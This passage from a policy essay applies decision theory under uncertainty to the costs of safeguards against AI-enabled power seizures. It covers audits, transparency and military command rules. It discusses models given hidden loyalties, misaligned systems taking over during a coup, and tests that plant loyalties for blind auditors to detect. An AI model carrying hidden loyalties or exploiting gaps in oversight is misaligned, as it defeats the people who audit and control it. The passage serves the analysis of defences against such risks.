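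The alternative is to use a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold their own precise view. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains a rule called maximality, under which one prefers an option only if every member expects it to do better. The committee would unanimously adopt the $300 million safeguard but split over the $30 billion one, so the rule would permit either adopting or rejecting the more expensive safeguard. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* calls an act determinately permissible if every member permits it and determinately impermissible if none does, so the $30 billion safeguard is neither.

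A rule that permits either choice causes problems when decisions come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga made this objection with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. In the encyclopedia's version, one bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Under such a rule, someone with no idea of the bias may refuse each bet when considering it separately, even though accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Philosophers disagree about whether a good rule must forbid refusing both.

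Government oversight of AI companies helps if the danger comes from company heads, but could make things worse if it comes from the president. Letting companies veto how the government uses their models helps against a president but could add to the danger from company heads. A committee that considered the two safeguards separately might reject both, even if together they would lower the risk from either source, so it is safer to judge such measures together.

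The maximin rule chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, so the choice depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are "seizure" and "no seizure", the worst result with a safeguard is a seizure that happens even though people have paid for protection, so maximin rejects any safeguard that can fail. It makes more sense to compare expected losses at each probability in the range. The worst case is then a 20% probability, at which the expected loss is 200C from doing nothing about the $30 billion safeguard's share of the risk and 181C from adopting the safeguard. Maximin now favours adoption, but only by ignoring every probability below 20%. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of climate-economy models, describes such decisions as often too conservative.

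Minimax regret uses both ends of the range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines regret as the gap between what an option achieves and the best anyone could have achieved knowing the truth. Rejecting the $30 billion safeguard has a regret of 19C if the risk is really 20%, while adopting it has a regret of 0.9C if the risk is really 0.1%. Adopting the safeguard is therefore the minimax-regret choice, because its worst-case regret is smaller.

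For a yes-or-no choice like this one, minimax regret amounts to using the midpoint of the range, about 10%, while maximin uses the top, 20%. A safeguard with a threshold of 15% would be adopted under maximin but rejected under minimax regret. Under both rules, someone can strengthen the case for a safeguard by raising the top of the range, even without new evidence. Raising it from 20% to 40%, for example, would double the midpoint.

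Minimax regret can also recommend partial adoption as a hedge. If costs and benefits rise in proportion to the number of systems covered, it would apply the safeguard with the 15% threshold to about a quarter of systems. Partial adoption is reasonable for medical treatments, where one patient's outcome doesn't depend on another's, but it is poor advice for armed robots because a plotter could use the unprotected three quarters.

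The rule works with competing models as well as with probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 model structures from published climate research and ranked policies by their largest regret across them. A forecaster could treat the six reference classes as competing models, any of which might be right. Their converted figures run from 1% to 27%, so the $30 billion safeguard at least breaks even under all of them, and the forecaster doesn't have to weight the classes. A slightly lower figure could change this result, because two of the six are exactly at the break-even threshold and one of those is mostly a guess.

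Robust decision making starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts test the policy against many combinations of assumptions, look for those in which it fails, and revise it. They also decide in advance which later events should trigger a change to the policy. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's purpose as better decisions, not better predictions. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* recommends such methods when experts can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, and all three are in dispute for AI-enabled power seizure.

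Audits of AI models, for example, would fail if one company were so far ahead that no outsider could understand its systems, or if the president controlled the auditors. Planners could respond by giving rival companies and congressional committees their own audit rights. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach for American strategy as a whole, aiming to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep long-term options open.

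| Rule | Safeguard with a 1% threshold | Safeguard with a 0.01% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise probabilities with maximality | Either choice is permissible | Adopt |
| Maximin, comparing expected losses | Adopt | Adopt |
| Minimax regret | Adopt | Adopt |
| Robust decision making | Start with the cheapest parts and set conditions for the rest | Adopt, then look for ways it could fail |

### What more information is worth

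Learning more about the risk is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. Adopting the $30 billion safeguard gains $120 billion if the risk is 5% and loses $24 billion if it is 0.2%, an average gain of $48 billion. Someone who knew the risk first would adopt the safeguard only at 5%, for an average gain of $60 billion. Knowing the risk is therefore worth $12 billion. For the $300 million safeguard it is worth nothing, because that safeguard is worth adopting at either risk. Waiting for research also leaves people less protected if AI becomes dangerous in the meantime.

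Using a set of probabilities can make it harder to learn from evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who starts by allowing every probability from zero to 100% will still allow all of them after seeing the evidence. A range of 0.1% to 20% moves, but slowly. To lift the whole range above 1%, an observation would have to be about ten times as likely in a world heading for a seizure as in one that isn't. To push the whole range below 1%, it would have to be about 25 times as likely in a world that isn't heading for a seizure as in one that is. No single news event is likely to be that informative.

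Several observations that would cost very little next to a $30 billion safeguard might together shift the estimate enough to guide the decision. Congressional staff could ask who can give orders to the first armed systems that work without human operators, and whether the manufacturer can change the systems' instructions after delivery. The estimate would rise if one person could do either alone. Researchers could survey officers anonymously about what they would do if the president and a court gave conflicting orders. The answers would help show whether American officers resemble officers elsewhere. Developers could disclose how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. A gap of a few weeks would lower the estimated chance of a seizure by a company head, and a gap of a year would raise it.

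### Comparing the safeguards

Forethought's report and Hadshar's work for 80,000 Hours recommend many safeguards. The table sorts four of them by rough cost and splits the military rules in two because their costs differ so much. The ratings are judgements informed by the paths to a coup that Forethought matches with each rule.

| Safeguard | Cost | Military route | Executive route | Company route |
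|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about AI systems and their use | Low | Some help | Some help | Strong |
| Rules for using military AI inside the country | Low | Strong | Strong | Some help |
| AI access for legislatures and courts | Low to moderate | Little help | Some help | Some help |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Moderate | Some help | Little help | Strong |
| Rules for all military AI | High | Strong | Strong | Strong if there are several suppliers |

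Transparency helps against every route to seizing power because nobody can resist a plot they don't know about. Forethought wants developers to report what their models can do (including models they use only internally), what instructions they train the models to follow, and who is using how much computing power. Where publication would be dangerous, the full information should go to auditors and to legislators from all major parties. The main drawbacks are leaks and lost trade secrets. But transparency only warns people of a plot, and stopping it depends on courts, legislators or voters who are able to act.

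Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wants the legislature and the judiciary to have excellent AI systems, so that the executive isn't the only branch with them, and investigative journalists to have the best models too. If 10,000 legislators, judges and staff each used $10,000 of AI a year, it would cost $3 billion over thirty years. With the loss from a seizure still at $30 trillion, that spending would be worthwhile if the probability of a seizure were above 0.1%, assuming access removes a tenth of the risk, or above 1% if it removes a hundredth.

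Sharing dangerous abilities more widely could also help terrorists or foreign governments, so Forethought recommends different levels of access for different abilities. It says strategic advice should usually be widely available, and hacking abilities should go first to the people defending critical systems. Weapons design should stay restricted, but with several government bodies overseeing it.

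Forethought thinks auditors looking for hidden loyalties need access to a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code and records behind them. That is a lot to ask of a company that guards its methods. Audits are most useful against company heads and do little to stop a president who openly demands that government AI obey him.

Every route to seizing power must pass a step where armed units either obey or stand aside, and rules for military AI apply at that step. Forethought's version would prevent any one person from commanding enough systems to stage a coup. Orders would go through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* similarly calls for multiple independent authorisations for extreme actions. Forethought also wants more than one AI company to help develop military systems,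 so that a single hidden loyalty couldn't affect all of them.

Extra approvals can cause delays that lose battles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy brief on autonomous weapons, recognises a serious military case for autonomy, though it also warns that modern AI behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. If the full rules made a $1 trillion annual defence budget 1% less effective, they would cost $300 billion over thirty years. If the risk is 2%, they would then have to remove half of it to break even. Limiting the extra approvals to operations on American soil would still cover a coup, which would have to happen there, and would avoid most of the cost, since armies seldom need to fight at home on a few seconds' notice.

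### Objections to acting on a wide range

The break-even rule can approve almost any safeguard if L is large enough. If L includes every future generation, it might be a trillion times C, which puts the threshold close to zero. The rule would then support placing every politician and AI engineer under constant surveillance if someone claimed this would reduce the risk by a tiny amount. It would also support putting all AI development under one government to prevent a war, although Forethought thinks this centralization could make a coup more likely. A huge L can justify opposite policies, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The calculations above avoid this problem by valuing the loss at one year of economic output. A safeguard that passes only with a much larger L needs good evidence that it would lower the risk at all.

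Some safeguards might also make other disasters more likely. 80,000 Hours grants that a sole AI developer would have less reason to neglect safety in order to keep up with competitors. A critic could go further and suppose that a dictator with AI would be a tenth as bad as AI systems seizing power for themselves, and that his rule would prevent them from doing so. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise above 10%, his seizure of power would then reduce the expected loss. On the same assumption about how bad each is, a safeguard that cut the risk of human seizure from 5% to 4.5% would do no net good if it raised the risk of AI takeover by 0.05 percentage points.

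The argument is weakest where it assumes that a human seizure would prevent an AI takeover. A plotter who relies on AI because people won't help him has few people left to check what the AI is doing, so his attempt may give misaligned systems a chance to take over. If he succeeds and the systems still obey him, they were probably under good control already, and he prevented little. How the risks of human seizure and AI takeover compare also depends on the safeguard. Audits can reveal hidden goals whether a person or the training process put them there, so they reduce both risks. Wider access to dangerous abilities is harder to defend on these grounds.

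A safeguard can also move the risk from one person to another. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that secretly builds a way to switch off its models if the government tries to use them to seize power. An audit would remove that check. Suppose government oversight cuts the risk from company heads from 3% to 2% but raises the risk from presidents from 4% to 4.5%. Counting only company heads, oversight removes a third of the risk, but the total falls only from 7% to 6.5%, so r is about 7%. Publicity can also backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or turning the subject into a partisan fight. Partly for that reason, Hadshar stopped framing her 80,000 Hours article around "AI-enabled coups".

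Steckler thinks advocates would do better to concentrate on the dangers that poorly controlled military AI already poses, because officials would take them more seriously and many of the same solutions would reduce the more distant risks. For military rules, his advice applies to human coups as well as rogue AI. If clear lines of command are worth having just for the accidents they prevent, C is effectively zero and nobody needs to agree on p. Preventing accidents wouldn't address hidden loyalties or AI for the courts, so the argument doesn't extend to them. Hadshar expects that existing work on inequality or monopolies won't lead to audits or to training AI to obey the law either. She also argues that so few people work on extreme power concentration that it could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction and still be a competitive use of someone's time. Her argument supports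 having a few more people work on the problem, but it doesn't justify an unlimited budget.

The most serious objection to the calculations is that r is as uncertain as p. 80,000 Hours says it isn't clear how much of the problem all the measures it lists would solve. A leader might also remove a safeguard before trying to seize power. If a rule would stop 40% of seizures while in force but has only a one-in-four chance of still being in force when a leader makes the attempt, r is 10%. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Both points suggest that r is above zero, but they don't show how large it is.

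If r could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the product of p and r ranges from 0.001% to 4%. The $30 billion safeguard is worth its cost only if the product is above 0.1%, so it could easily not be worth it. The $300 million safeguard breaks even at 0.001%, the bottom of the range, provided that it can't increase the risk.

Unlike p, r can be partly measured before a seizure happens. Forethought recommends that testers try to plant hidden loyalties in a developer's models under realistic conditions. Auditors who didn't know which models had been altered could then look for the loyalties. If they found only two in ten, there would be little reason to pay for more audits until the methods improved. Finding nine in ten would be encouraging, but a company head with better AI than the testers could hide a loyalty more effectively, so the true detection rate would probably be lower.
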